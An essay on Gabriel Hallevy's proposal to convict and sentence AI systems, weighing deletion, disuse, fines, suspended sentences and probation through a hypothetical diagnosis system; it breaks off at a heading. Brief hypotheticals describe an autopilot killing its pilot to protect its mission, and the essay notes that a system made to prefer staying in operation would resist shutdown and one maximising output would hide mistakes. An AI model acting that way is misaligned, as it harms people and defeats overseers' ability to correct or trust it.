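# Gabriel Hallevy's proposal of probation and suspended sentences for AI systems

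## Why would a court ever sentence an AI system?

Gabriel Hallevy, a professor of criminal law at Ono Academic College in Israel, argues that an AI system can itself be guilty of a crime, whether or not its programmer or user is also guilty. The system may be software alone or software with a robot body. A court that convicted one would have to sentence it, and Hallevy thinks judges could adapt the punishments they already give people, including probation and suspended prison terms.

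The idea dates from 2010, when Hallevy published several articles on it in the United States and Australia. Hallevy (2010) set out the general theory in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, and a companion article, *I, Robot- I, Criminal*, addressed the same question for robots. The first was translated into Turkish as *Yapay Zekaya Sahip Varlıkların Cezai Sorumluluğu* (2018). *When Robots Kill* (2013), a book for general readers as well as lawyers, covered only physical robots and only homicide. Some readers asked for the full theory, and Hallevy (2015) extended it in *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems* to all advanced AI systems, all offences, and accomplices as well as principal offenders. His position has changed little since, and *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles* (2019) still presents the theory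 as working "within the current definitions of criminal law".

Giannini's doctoral dissertation for the universities of Florence and Maastricht, *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, treats Hallevy as the predecessor of almost all later discussion of the subject. The lawyer Norm Pattis, reviewing Hallevy's 2015 book in *AI and the Criminal Law* on Pattis Blog, complains of page after page of confusing prose but recommends the book because he could find no other systematic treatment.

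### Three models of liability

Two of Hallevy's three models of liability hold a human liable. Under *perpetration via another*, the AI system counts as an innocent agent, like a small child whom an adult sends to steal. In Hallevy's example, a programmer writes software that makes a factory robot set the factory on fire at night, when nobody is there. The programmer is the arsonist, and the robot has the same legal status as a screwdriver that a burglar uses to force a window.

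The *natural-probable-consequence* model covers offences that nobody planned. Hallevy imagines an autopilot instructed to protect its mission. When the human pilot sees a storm ahead and tries to turn back, the software classes this as a threat to the mission and cuts off the pilot's air supply. The programmer didn't intend a death, but if a reasonable programmer would have foreseen it, the charge is negligent killing. Hallevy is harsher when the programmer intended a crime and the AI system departed from the plan. If someone builds a robot to rob a bank and it kills a person who resists, the builder is liable for an intentional killing.

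*Direct liability* makes the AI system itself the offender. It does not reduce the guilt of any humans involved, so a court could convict both a careless programmer and the software over the same death.

A case from the 2015 book, which Giannini quotes at length, combines the models. A medical AI system diagnoses certain diseases from patients' symptoms, using machine learning to generalise from earlier cases. It misdiagnoses one patient, who receives the wrong treatment, grows worse and dies. An analysis of the system's activity then shows that the system itself was negligent, and Hallevy holds that it meets both the factual and the mental requirements of negligent homicide. If the programmer had built the system to kill patients, the programmer would have committed murder using the system as a tool. The programmer did not, so the remaining possibility is that the death was a probable consequence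 of the original programming.

If the programmer and the doctors were all careful, though, no human is guilty of anything. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) think criminal law falls short when an AI system causes certain kinds of harm and nobody can identify a human criminal responsible for it. This gap gives direct liability its practical appeal, but it isn't enough to justify a trial, since many accidental deaths involve no crime and the law leaves them to other remedies. According to Giannini, Abbott believes that one could make a coherent case for punishing AI, but that doing it would still be a bad idea because less disruptive alternatives exist.

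### What direct liability requires

Hallevy's central claim about criminal law is that a conviction requires only two elements. The external element (*actus reus*) is the conduct that the offence forbids, and the internal element (*mens rea*) is the state of mind that goes with it. A spider can bite and a parrot can repeat an insult, but neither commits a crime because neither has the required state of mind. On this view, any entity that meets both requirements is guilty, whether it is a human, a company or an AI system.

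Hallevy thinks an AI system can easily meet the conduct requirement for a crime. When software moves a robot's hydraulic arm and the arm hits someone standing nearby, he counts that as the act in an assault. Where the system has a duty to act, doing nothing is enough. Many criminal lawyers, however, hold that only a willed movement is an act. In his 2015 book, Hallevy dismisses this as a "mongrel requirement" that belongs to the past. Giannini points out that Hallevy's position is far from the dominant theory in Western criminal law.

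The main difficulty is the mental element of a crime. Hallevy's 2015 book divides awareness into two steps, taking in factual data through the senses and forming a usable general picture from it. Hallevy compares a human guard with a robot guard. Each detects a movement, calls out to ask who is there, and checks the voice and face against memory. The robot never falls asleep, and Hallevy concludes that it passes the test for awareness better than the human does.

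Intent is harder to establish, since having a camera and a processor doesn't obviously mean that a system wants anything. Hallevy's 2010 article treats a program's goal as an intention without further argument. By 2015 he relies on a presumption about human offenders, that a person who acts with awareness and foresees a result as very probable counts as having intended it. A chess program can estimate how likely a move is to lead to a win and choose its moves on that basis. By this reasoning, software that made the same kind of estimate about a person's death, found it very probable, and went ahead would have intended to kill.

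For the diagnosis system nobody needs to prove intent. Negligence, as Hallevy defines it, is unawareness of a fact in someone capable of awareness, where a reasonable person could and should have known. A court, with a computer scientist as expert, would put three questions:

1. Was the AI system unaware of the fact?
2. Does it have the general capability of awareness?
3. Could a reasonable person have been aware of the fact?

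In the diagnosis case, the answers might be that the system missed the disease, that it can process symptoms of that sort, and that a competent doctor would have caught it. The second answer needs the most scrutiny. Charney observes in *Can Androids Plead Automatism?*, a review of *When Robots Kill*, that even offences that need no intent require an offender capable of awareness. So this fairly modest conviction depends on Hallevy's account of awareness as much as a murder conviction would.

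Hallevy does not require an offender to have a conscience. "Evil is not required," he told the *Boston Globe* reporter Neyfakh (2013), in *Should we put robots on trial?*; the offender only has to be aware of what it is doing. In his 2010 article, he accepts that an AI system could not commit the few offences that depend on an emotion, such as hate crimes, but he sees no obstacle for the rest. He also applies the usual defences to AI systems with some adaptation, so that software infected by a computer virus might have a defence similar to a person's defence of intoxication.

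### The precedent of the corporation

Courts convict corporations even though they have no bodies or feelings, and Hallevy's 2010 argument for punishing AI systems relies heavily on this. He writes that corporations in something like their modern form have existed since the fourteenth century, and that lawyers long followed a maxim drawn from Roman law that an association cannot commit a crime. An English court broke with that maxim in 1635. In Hallevy's view, it would have been outrageous to leave corporations outside the law, because they take part in human life and crimes happen through them, and he sees no substantive legal difference in the case of AI systems. He accepts that the comparison also applies to rights. In an email to Reason magazine for its article *Roombas in the Big House?*, he explained that corporations get certain basic rights as part of the "deal", including the right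 to sue, and that AI systems might be in much the same position.

The analogy shows that an offender need not be able to suffer, but it shows less about minds, because a company's mental state comes from people. The law firm Afik Law explains that, under the theory of corporate "organs", a corporation meets the requirements of a legal rule through the acts and thoughts of the humans who serve as its organs. The company can be liable even when the individual is not, but a human still did the thinking. The diagnosis system has no director whose knowledge a court could attribute to it, so any awareness would have to be its own, and whether it had any is in dispute.

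Giannini reports a related complaint from the legal scholar Ying Hu, who favours criminal liability for some robots. Hu says Hallevy seems to assume that once the law punishes corporations, punishing robots needs little further justification. Hallevy himself says that lawyers had to devise legal solutions so that companies could meet the two elements, which is in tension with the claim that AI systems can meet them under existing rules.

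### Does the theory humanise software?

Giannini describes Hallevy's treatment of awareness and will as a "humanization" of AI systems, and the first case in Hallevy's 2010 article illustrates the problem. In 1981 a robot killed a 37-year-old worker at a Japanese factory. Hallevy writes that the robot mistook the man for a threat to its mission, calculated that the most efficient way to remove the threat was to push him into a neighbouring machine, and then went back to work. IFLScience's *The first person ever killed by a robot died 45 years ago* gives a plainer account. Kenji Urada was checking a malfunctioning robot at a Kawasaki plant and reportedly switched it on by accident after leaping over a safety barrier, and a mechanical arm killed him. This account explains the death without a threat, a mission or a calculation. A prosecutor who began from Hallevy's description would have attributed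 a state of mind to a machine that probably had none.

Charney objects that Hallevy never says how capable an AI system has to be before it can be guilty. Hallevy calls the systems that qualify "strong AI" and leaves readers to piece together what that means. Charney also judged that existing systems fell short of the awareness and volition Hallevy describes, whereas Hallevy, according to Neyfakh, thought robots had been sophisticated enough since the 1980s. AI systems have become so much more capable since Charney's review appeared in 2015 that this second objection is now much weaker, but Hallevy's proposal still lacks a threshold.

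Hallevy replies that critics demand too much. An offender can lack many human abilities and still be guilty, he argues in a passage of *When Robots Kill* that Reason quotes, because the law requires "only some" of them. This seems right against someone who insists on a conscience or a sense of good and evil, at least if Hallevy's two elements are the whole of the law. But it doesn't settle what "aware" means. The people who wrote these rules had humans in mind, and humans both process facts and experience knowing them, so nobody had to say which of the two the law required. Hallevy takes it to be the processing. A judge could decide that the law also requires the experience, and acquit the diagnosis system without changing the wording of the offence.

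Hallevy states his thesis most carefully in the preface to his 2015 book, where he allows that perhaps nobody should impose criminal liability on technological systems, or at least not yet. He argues that unless the basic definitions of criminal law change, "this odd consequence is inevitable". He is describing where he thinks the existing rules lead, so a reader who finds the result absurd can accept his reasoning and ask the legislature for new definitions. "Inevitable" is still too strong, because the consequence also depends on his reading of awareness and intent, and convicting people and companies does not commit courts to that reading.

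### Choosing a sentence

Suppose a court accepts the reading and convicts the diagnosis system of negligent homicide. It then needs a sentence, and some purpose for the sentence to serve. The 2015 book works with the four standard purposes:

- *Retribution*: punishing because the offender deserves it.
- *Deterrence*: preventing offences by threat, whether the threat is aimed at the offender (special deterrence) or at everybody else (general deterrence).
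- *Rehabilitation*: changing the offender so that it no longer offends.
- *Incapacitation*: taking away its ability to offend.

Giannini reports that Hallevy considers rehabilitation and incapacitation the only purposes of punishment relevant to the machine itself. But Hallevy told the *Washington Post* that any punishment for humans can be applied to a robot after some "fine-tuning adjustments". Afflictor's *I Don’t Think That Imprisonment For Robots Would Be Effective* reproduces part of the interview.

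Two of those punishments, which people easily confuse, leave a human offender out of prison. A suspended sentence is a prison term that the offender serves only after committing a further offence of a specified kind. As Hallevy describes it, the old term is then added to the new one. Before that, the sentence exists only in the legal records and has no physical effect on anyone. Probation starts at once. The offender lives in the community under supervision and has to keep to conditions, such as reporting to an officer or attending treatment, with further sanctions for breach. Some legal systems combine the two. A person can break a condition of probation without committing a crime, for example by missing an appointment, but that would not trigger a plain suspended sentence.

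## How does Hallevy turn human punishments into punishments for AI?

A judge could not send the diagnosis system to prison for a year, because it is only software, and it has no bank account from which to pay a fine instead. Hallevy raises both problems towards the end of his 2010 article and points out that lawyers met similar ones when courts began to convict corporations. Their solution was for courts to impose a punishment unchanged if a company can take it in the same way as a person, as with a fine, and to adjust it otherwise.

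To adjust a punishment for an AI system, Hallevy asks three questions:

1. What does the punishment fundamentally mean for a human?
2. How does it affect an AI system?
3. Which practical measure would carry the same meaning for an AI system?

Hallevy thinks the great advantage of this adjustment test is that a punishment keeps its meaning whether the offender is a person or a machine. He applies the test to the death penalty, imprisonment, community service, fines and suspended sentences.

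### Deletion and disuse

The death penalty takes a person's life. Hallevy takes the "life" of an AI system to be its existence as an independent entity, whether it has a physical form, as a robot does, or consists only of software on a computer or network server. The equivalent of execution is therefore to delete the software that controls the system. He stresses that a deleted system, like a dead person, cannot offend again.

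Deleting the diagnosis system would erase the program but leave the hospital's computers untouched. It would work only if the court found every copy. A hospital that restored the software from a backup would get the same blind spot back, and Hallevy's account of deletion doesn't address this. In the *Washington Post* interview on Afflictor, he told Dylan Matthews that the death penalty for a robot would mean shutting it down. That is weaker than deletion, because somebody can switch the robot on again.

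Imprisonment takes away a person's liberty, including the freedom to move about and run their own life. Hallevy defines an AI system's "liberty" as its freedom to act in its own field, such as a medical system's freedom to take part in operations or a factory system's freedom to manufacture. The equivalent of a prison term is a fixed period in which nobody may let the system do its work.

A one-year sentence would thus require the hospital to stop using the diagnosis system for a year. The system could not misdiagnose anyone during that time, but afterwards it would restart with the same software and make the same mistake with the next patient who had the same symptoms. Giannini reports that in the 2015 book Hallevy describes rehabilitating a machine as refining its learning process so that it makes better decisions, and keeps incapacitation as a last resort for systems that prove unable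 to change this way. By that standard, a year of disuse is a strange first choice for a system that its engineers might be able to retrain.

Hallevy defends translating punishments for companies in the same way. According to Afflictor, he told Matthews that a company's freedom is its legal capability to do business, so a company sentenced to six years' imprisonment may not do business for six years. Jerry Kaplan, in an extract published by Fortune (2015), thinks it obvious that nobody can sentence a corporation to ten years in prison. Kaplan means a physical prison, while Hallevy means any measure that stops the offender from doing what it normally does, so they don't really disagree about what a court could do to a company.

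### Community service and fines

Community service often replaces a short prison term. For a human offender, according to Hallevy, it means compulsory labour for the community. AI systems already work for private benefit, for example by making factory workers' jobs quicker and easier, and he sees no reason why they couldn't work for the public in the same way. This punishment needs less adjustment than imprisonment because the AI system actually performs the labour.

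Hallevy prefers community service for robots. According to Afflictor's excerpt of the interview, he doubted that imprisonment would be as effective for robots as it is for humans, and he thought a fine was the most effective punishment for a company. He suggested that a household robot that committed an offence might spend the next few months helping in the community library or cleaning the streets. The adjustment test does not consider effectiveness, so a measure can pass it and still be a poor choice of sentence.

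His preference is difficult to apply to the diagnosis system, which can't clean streets. The obvious public work for it is a year of free diagnoses at a public clinic, but that is the activity that killed a patient. Unless somebody repaired the fault first, the punishment would expose more patients to it. A judge could limit the system to safer work, such as sorting old records, or require a doctor to check every diagnosis. A more versatile AI system would give the judge more choice.

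Somebody would also have to turn the sentence into instructions the software could follow. Lemley and Casey (2019), in *Remedies for Robots*, discuss the related case of injunctions, which are court orders to do something or to stop doing it. They expect that even telling a robot not to do something will often be hard, and that ordering it to do something may be harder still. A person on community service can ask the supervisor what "help in the library" involves. Some AI systems can now do that too, but a program that only matches symptoms to diseases can't.

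Hallevy says that an AI system with money or property would pay a fine as people and companies do, but most AI systems own nothing. For those systems, he argues from the origin of property, citing John Locke. Most people and companies acquire their property through labour, so a fine transfers the product of labour to the state. An offender could just as well transfer the labour directly. An AI system without property would therefore pay its fine in work for the public, which Hallevy accepts would be no different from community service.

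Human offenders who can't pay a fine usually face a substitute too, often prison, but the rate for converting a fine into work is harder to defend. Suppose the court fines the diagnosis system $50,000 and values each diagnosis at $5. The system would owe the public 10,000 diagnoses, which would take a little over a day at ten seconds each. A person working off the same fine at $20 an hour would need 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. The state would receive the same value from both, but only the person would give up a year. Whoever normally collects the $5 would bear the cost of the system's fine.

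Legislatures could make the substitution unnecessary by letting AI systems own money, but the public may not like it. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, by Lima, Cha and colleagues, reports two studies with 3,559 participants, in which people wanted to punish automated agents but were unwilling to grant them assets or physical independence. An AI system would need assets to pay a fine in money, and disuse would count as a loss of liberty only if the system had some independence that the court could take away.

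### Other lists of punishments

Like Hallevy, Ying Hu tries to match human punishments with measures for machines. Hu wants a criminal code for robots that can make moral decisions and communicate their reasons, and proposes four sanctions in *Robot Criminals* (2019). Giannini, who lists the sanctions, counts Hu among the few legal scholars who say what punishing an AI system would look like in practice.

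| Human measure | Hallevy's equivalent | Hu's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Death penalty | Deleting the controlling software | Physically destroying the robot |
| Imprisonment | Disuse for a fixed period | Preventing anyone from putting the robot to use |
| Community service | Compulsory work for the public | None |
| Fine | Payment from the system's property or, if it has none, public work | Payment from an insurance fund |
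| Hospital order | None | Destroying or rewriting the robot's moral algorithms |

Hu and Hallevy agree almost exactly about prison. For the death penalty, Hu would destroy the machine, while Hallevy would delete the program. Hallevy's version suits the diagnosis system better because that system has no body, and destroying a robot achieves little if its software survives on a server. Hu's insurance fund solves the problem of offenders that have no money without converting what they owe into labour, although other people would have to pay into the fund.

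Hu's most useful addition is the hospital order, which sends a mentally disordered offender for treatment instead of to prison. Its AI equivalent, rewriting the part of the software that produced the bad decision, is the only measure in the table aimed at the cause of the offence. For the diagnosis system it would mean retraining, which a sensible hospital would want anyway. But Hu's category also includes *destroying* the moral algorithms, and a robot that lost them might be closer to Hallevy's deleted offender than to a treated patient. The human labels are loose enough that the same change to software could count as treatment or as partial execution.

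The legal scholars Markwalder and Simmler start from a different requirement, that the punishment must hurt the machine, according to Horizons' *What happens if a chatbot instigates a murder?* They suggest restricting a robot's computing capacity in place of prison, or scrapping it as a kind of death sentence. A practical advantage of restricting capacity is that a court could do it by degrees, whereas disuse is all or nothing. But it's hard to see how this would hurt the machine, since a slower computer is a nuisance to the people who use it. Markwalder concedes that these punishments are not the same as they are for people, and that the whole subject is still science fiction.

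### Does the meaning survive the translation?

Hallevy matches human punishments to punishments for AI by what he takes each punishment to mean. He says that prison means the loss of liberty, so he looks for something in an AI system that he can call liberty and takes that away. But a year in prison is also bad for people because they want to be somewhere else, miss other people, and lose one of a limited number of years. Software that nobody runs for a year doesn't spend the year waiting. When somebody restarts it, it continues from where it stopped, as it would after a night of maintenance.

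Community service has a similar problem. A human offender gives up free time and works without pay, but the diagnosis system had neither free time nor pay before its conviction, and it never chose its work. The sentence would change only who benefits from its labour.

Hallevy's adjustment test works for deletion, disuse, public work and fines because he describes each as the loss of something an observer can check from outside, namely existence, activity, labour or property. He leaves out flogging, whose meaning is pain. If software feels no pain, no practical measure could carry that meaning, and the test would produce no answer. This counts against his remark to the *Washington Post* that any punishment for humans can be adapted for a robot.

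By the same method, a court could imprison a car by impounding it for a year, which would take away its freedom to drive, and could execute it by crushing it. Hallevy has a good reply, which is that no court could convict the car in the first place. But this reply makes the punishment depend entirely on the conviction. For the hospital, a year's disuse after a guilty verdict is the same event as a year's withdrawal of a defective product. If one of them is a punishment, the verdict makes it so, and the adjustment test supplies only the practical details.

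Hu avoids this problem by adopting, as Giannini explains, the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's definition of punishment, which requires among other things "pain or other consequences normally considered unpleasant". Hu takes this to mean what ordinary members of the community consider unpleasant, so it doesn't matter whether the robot minds. This is partly reasonable, because courts don't check whether each prisoner dislikes prison, and a man who is happier in prison than outside has still served his sentence. But he is an exception, since most prisoners do dislike prison. Hallevy offers no evidence that any AI system minds disuse, so the community would be judging disuse unpleasant by imagining what it would be like for a human.

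European courts once applied human punishments to animals. The European Review of Books describes trials that ended in execution or an order to leave town, and insects that had destroyed crops could be excommunicated. The sixteenth-century French jurist Barthélemy Chassenée wrote a treatise on excommunicating insects. Excommunication is serious for a believer, but it takes nothing from a locust, just as a fine takes nothing from the diagnosis system, which has no money. In 1916 more than 2,500 people in Tennessee watched the hanging of Mary, an elephant who had killed her trainer. Mary could suffer, so in that respect she was a better candidate for punishment than software that can't.

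This objection matters little if the court only wants to prevent further harm. Disuse stops the diagnosis system from misdiagnosing anyone for a year, and deletion stops it permanently, whether or not the system minds. The objection matters more to Hallevy's claim that the punishment has kept its meaning, because most people would say that part of what makes something a punishment is that it is bad for the one who receives it. Kaplan makes this point in the Fortune extract by imagining a judge whose order effectively punishes a robot's owner and compensates the victim, and asking whether the judge has done justice to the robot.

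The answer could be yes for some future machine. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that designers of autonomous military robots should aim to make them sensitive to moral considerations and responsive to human criticism and blame. A diagnosis system that learned from blame could learn from a verdict, but perhaps not from the year of disuse that followed. For disuse to be bad for the system, its designers would have to make it prefer to stay in operation. It would then have a reason to resist anyone who tried to switch it off, even for repairs.

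## How would probation or a suspended sentence work on an AI system?

A suspended sentence seems like the easiest human punishment to apply to a machine, because nobody has to do anything to the offender. Hallevy made a similar argument in 2010. He writes that Western courts suspend sentences instead of actually imprisoning offenders in order to strengthen deterrence. For a human, suspension means a serious threat of prison, but he argues that in practice it is only an entry in the state's criminal records, which work the same way for a person, a company or an AI system. He concludes that suspension needs no adjustment for AI, provided the record identifies the system specifically and exactly.

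In a hypothetical case, a court convicts the diagnosis system of negligent homicide and sentences it to a year of disuse. The court suspends the sentence for three years, to be imposed if the system commits another negligent killing in that time. A clerk enters the sentence in the register, and the hospital keeps using the system without interruption. Eighteen months later, the system misses the same disease in another patient with the same symptoms, and the patient dies. The court convicts the system again and sentences it to another year of disuse for the new offence. It then adds the suspended year, as it would for a person, so the hospital can't use the system for two years.

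During those eighteen months, nobody had to repair the software. A doctor under the same sentence would probably have read up on the disease, ordered more tests or asked colleagues for second opinions. A court can leave the method to the doctor, because someone who is afraid of prison will look for a way to improve. The software carries on as before unless an engineer changes it, and a plain suspended sentence doesn't require any engineer to change it.

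### Record and threat

Hallevy's own adjustment test creates a difficulty here. If suspension means a threat of prison, a matching measure would have to threaten the AI system. He offers the entry in the records, which is only how the state administers the punishment. That entry wouldn't deter the AI system, just as it wouldn't deter a person who never heard about it.

Giannini reports that in his 2015 book Hallevy considers deterrence useless for punishing robots, which removes the purpose he gave to suspended sentences five years earlier. A suspended sentence also relies on the threat of imprisonment, and in an interview on Afflictor Hallevy doubted that imprisonment would be as effective for robots as for humans.

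For the record to work as a threat, the AI system would need information about the sentence, and it would have to be able to predict which of its actions might trigger it and act differently. It would also need a goal that disuse would frustrate. Kaplan partly supports this last point in the Fortune extract, where he argues that humans, corporations and "synthetic intellects" all have a purpose or goal, at least in the context of the crime, and that punishments relate to those goals. But the diagnosis system's goal, so far as it has one, is to match each patient's symptoms to the right disease. A year out of use produces no wrong matches, so it wouldn't frustrate that goal. Disuse would frustrate the goal of a system built to diagnose as many patients as possible, but such a system would also have a reason to hide its mistakes.

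The offence in this case is negligence, and an offender can't decide to avoid a mistake it doesn't know it is making. Threats reduce human negligence by making people more careful in general. Software can have a counterpart, such as a confidence threshold below which it refers the patient to a doctor. If the system raised its own threshold in response to a conviction, the threat would have worked much as it does on a person. In an ordinary product, though, an engineer sets the threshold, so the threat would influence the engineer or the hospital that pays the engineer.

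AI systems based on language models can at least be told about their sentence. A hospital could write into such a system's standing instructions that it is under a suspended sentence and that another negligent death will put it out of use for two years. This might well make its answers more cautious. But an instruction to be cautious might do the same, and the notice would have the same effect even if no court had imposed the sentence.

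Hallevy could defend the suspended sentence even if he conceded that an AI system can't respond to a threat, because the sentence commits the court in advance to taking the system out of use after another offence. This is a reasonable rule for a machine, since one fatal error might be a fluke but a second suggests that the fault is still there. It also fits Hallevy's 2015 book, which reserves incapacitation for systems that have proved unable to change. The hospital would also have notice and could arrange a replacement.

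A suspended sentence is slow as a safety rule, because it takes effect only after another death and another conviction, when a series of near misses might have revealed the danger months earlier. The period of disuse also depends on the seriousness of the offences, but patients need the system to stay out of use until somebody has repaired it, which might take a week or might never happen.

Courts don't always keep such commitments, either. *Suspended Sentences and Service Labor in Israel* (2017), which examines the sanction in Hallevy's own country, argues that a new type of sentence can reduce imprisonment when the legislature introduces it but have a very different effect later, sometimes even increasing imprisonment, as the legislature and the courts forget its original purpose. For various offences, Israeli offenders in breach of a suspended sentence have been less likely to go to prison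 than similar offenders who were not in breach. A judge who finds the combined term too harsh has a reason to look for a way to avoid imposing it. That reason could be strong in the case of the diagnosis system, because if a whole region relied on it by the time of the second conviction, two years of disuse might cause more deaths than the fault.

### Which system carries the record?

Hallevy's condition of exact identification is hard to meet for an AI system. A person has one body, and a company has a registration number that stays the same when its name or staff changes, but software has no obvious equivalent.

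The strictest identifier would be a digital fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from the software's files. It picks out the convicted version almost perfectly, but changing a single character in the files produces a different code, so the hospital could clear the system's record by correcting a spelling mistake in a menu. If the court registered the product's name instead, every hospital's copy would share the record. If it registered only the installation where the patient died, the hospital could clear the record by replacing that installation with a new copy, which would have the same fault.

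A suspended sentence is more severe if all copies of a system share one record. Suppose that a doctor and a diagnosis system each make one negligent fatal error in every 100,000 diagnoses. The doctor makes 2,000 diagnoses a year, so she would make one such error every fifty years on average and have about a 6% chance of making another within a three-year suspension. If forty hospitals each use the system for 10,000 diagnoses a year, it would make an average of four fatal errors a year. The same suspended sentence would be unlikely to take effect against the doctor but would almost certainly lead to the system's shutdown, even though both have the same error rate.

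Treating each hospital's copy as a separate offender would correct the arithmetic, since each copy would average one fatal error every ten years. But all forty copies would have the same fault, and each could kill a patient before any of them reoffended.

The copies may not stay identical, either. Hallevy's diagnosis system generalises from earlier cases, and if it continues to learn after installation, the copy in a children's hospital will soon differ from the copy in a rural clinic. All the copies would share a fault from the original training, but a fault learned from one clinic's unusual patients would be limited to that clinic's copy. A court would need an expert to trace the fault before it could identify which software it had convicted.

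Retraining causes the most trouble, because it is also the remedy. Suppose engineers retrain the convicted system until it no longer makes the mistake. If the law counts the result as a new system, the suspended sentence lapses. If the law counts it as the same system, the record stays with software that may have little in common with the version that killed the patient. People who reform also keep their records, but they are clearly still the same people. A supplier can replace a product's whole model overnight and keep its name and interface. Many AI products also combine one company's general model with another company's instructions and data, and the same model may serve thousands of other customers. It isn't clear whether the offender would then be the general model or only the hospital's version.

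A legislature could settle this by convention, as it does for companies. It could give each AI system a number that survives updates and require the owner to report every change. That would meet Hallevy's condition, but owners could exploit it by retiring the convicted system and registering a nearly identical one, much as some people close an indebted company and open another. The register would need a rule about successors, and the most sensible one is probably that the record follows any software that still has the fault. Engineers could test for the fault by running the software on the old cases. But a system would then lose its record as soon as it passed the test, so the record would work like a recall notice for a defective product.

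### Probation and its corporate model

Hallevy gives probation much less attention in his 2010 article. He asks how a court could impose it on an AI system, but doesn't include it among the five punishments to which he then applies the adjustment test. He mentions it again only to note that some legal systems combine it with community service. Giannini reports that the section of Hallevy's 2015 book on imposing specific punishments on AI technology covers probation and suspended imprisonment. Giannini doesn't say in the summary who would supervise the system, on what conditions, for how long, or what would follow a breach. Still, probation would be a natural way to supervise the retraining that Hallevy counts as rehabilitation.

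Corporate probation is the closest working model. Hallevy's 2010 footnote on how lawyers learned to punish companies cites Richard Gruner's 1988 article on the subject, and American federal courts now follow detailed rules in chapter eight of the US Sentencing Guidelines. Under these rules, a court should put a company on probation if, for example, it has at least fifty employees and no effective programme for preventing and detecting crime, or if it has to change to reduce the likelihood of further offences.

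Probation for a felony lasts one to five years, during which the company must not commit another crime. The court may also order the company to publicise its conviction at its own expense, set up a compliance programme and report regularly on its progress. Probation officers or outside experts may inspect the company's books without warning and question its staff. If the company breaches its probation, the court can extend the term, tighten the conditions, or revoke probation and sentence the company again.

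An order for the diagnosis system could follow the same plan. The right-hand column is invented and is not Hallevy's.

| | Company under the US guidelines | Diagnosis system (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Probation officer, sometimes with outside experts | Court-appointed software engineer and doctor |
| Term | One to five years for a felony | Two years |
| Conditions | No further crimes; often a compliance programme, reports and inspections | Retraining on the missed disease; a doctor's check of every diagnosis for six months; a monthly test on 500 new cases, with at most ten misses |
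| Breach | Longer term, stricter conditions or a new sentence | More retraining and checks, then a year of disuse |

Suppose the system passes its tests for eight months and then misses the disease in 21 of the 500 cases, mostly in older patients. No patient has died and the system has committed no new offence, but it is in breach. The court brings back the doctor's check and orders more retraining, and if the system fails again, it goes out of use for a year. A plain suspended sentence would have had no effect at this point.

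In some ways an AI system is easier to supervise than a person. A probation officer may see an offender for an hour every few weeks and relies largely on what the offender chooses to disclose. The engineer can read a log of every diagnosis and run a copy of the system on thousands of difficult cases where a wrong answer harms nobody.

Deciding what counts as a breach is harder for an AI system than for a person who misses an appointment, because a test score depends partly on luck. A system with a true miss rate of 1%, half the permitted rate, would still have more than a one-in-four chance of failing at least one of the 24 monthly tests. The court should therefore treat a single failure as a reason to test again before it imposes any penalty.

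The comparison with companies fails because an AI system has no managers to carry out the conditions. A company's managers have the authority to act for it, so if they don't file a report, the company is in breach. For the diagnosis system, the hospital's staff would have to arrange the retraining, send the reports and let the inspectors in. If they missed a deadline, the court could put the software out of use for the staff's failure, or it could penalise a hospital that was never on trial. It would be simpler to bind the hospital directly, as a licence does, by allowing it to use the system only while it kept to the conditions.

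### Does retraining reform an AI system?

Probation of this kind makes sense only if further learning corrects the offender. A court might order the hospital to retrain the diagnosis system on the disease it missed and test it on the same disease. The system could pass every monthly test and still be dangerous for patients whose symptoms were slightly different.

A careful supervisor would hide the test cases from the engineers who retrained the system and would draw some cases from other hospitals, age groups and diseases. Those cases would also show whether the retraining had made the system worse at something it used to do well.

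Finding out why the system went wrong would be better still, but it may be impossible. According to Giannini, Christina Mulligan, who favours punishing robots, argues that some of them will run on algorithms so opaque that even the most skilled examiner couldn't explain their behaviour afterwards. The supervisor would have to judge such a system by its results, and good results on 500 cases don't show what it will do with a patient unlike any of them. Later updates could also undo a successful correction, so the tests would need to be repeated after each update, even once the two years were over.

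A system that misses a disease lacks a skill that more examples may well teach it, and doctors can check its answers. Retraining would be harder to trust with an offender like the autopilot in Hallevy's 2010 article, which cut off the pilot's air supply to protect its mission. A court would want the autopilot never to treat people as obstacles, but retraining might only teach it to leave the air supply alone.

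## Does punishing an AI system deter anyone or give anyone their deserts?

Hallevy's scheme depends heavily on retraining because he rejects both retribution and deterrence as reasons for punishing the machine itself. According to Giannini, he still thinks both could be valuable when a court punishes the humans who took part in the offence. Hallevy's table of contents shows only about two pages on which purposes suit AI systems, compared with about nine on deterrence in general and seventeen on the punishments themselves.

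After this concession, the objections that software can't be frightened and that it deserves nothing no longer apply to Hallevy's position. But his remaining justifications for punishment are rehabilitation and incapacitation, which don't obviously need a criminal court.

### What would a conviction add to a repair?

After the diagnosis system kills a patient, the hospital can retrain it or a regulator can withdraw it without proving that it was capable of awareness. A criminal court would have to acquit without that proof. Suppose the patient's disease was so rare that no reasonable doctor would have suspected it. The system would not be negligent by Hallevy's own test, so the court could not order retraining, even though the next patient with that disease would be in the same danger.

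Requiring a conviction stops the state from locking up anybody whom an official considers dangerous. Under what Abbott and Sarch call the desert constraint, the state also may not punish offenders more than their culpability warrants, even if a harsher sentence would save lives. They see no reason to extend this constraint to AI systems, which in their view aren't conscious and have no interests or well-being. If they are right, an AI system has no interests for a trial to protect. A hospital that owned the system would want a hearing before it lost expensive equipment, but a licensing tribunal could provide one.

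Hallevy defends the use of criminal law in a passage of *When Robots Kill* that Reason quotes. He writes that criminal law gives people "a sense of personal confidence", and that this confidence suffers if anyone is exempt, because those who are exempt "have no incentive to obey the law". This is an argument from deterrence. If threats don't work on robots, criminal law gives them no incentive either, and the public's confidence would be mistaken. Hallevy could drop the claim about incentives and say only that people feel safer knowing that courts deal with dangerous machines, but they might feel even safer if an inspector could withdraw a machine before it killed anyone.

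The argument about confidence partly answers Hu's complaint that Hallevy hardly justifies punishing robots, but it doesn't fit Hallevy's later view of deterrence.

### Deterring the people behind the machine

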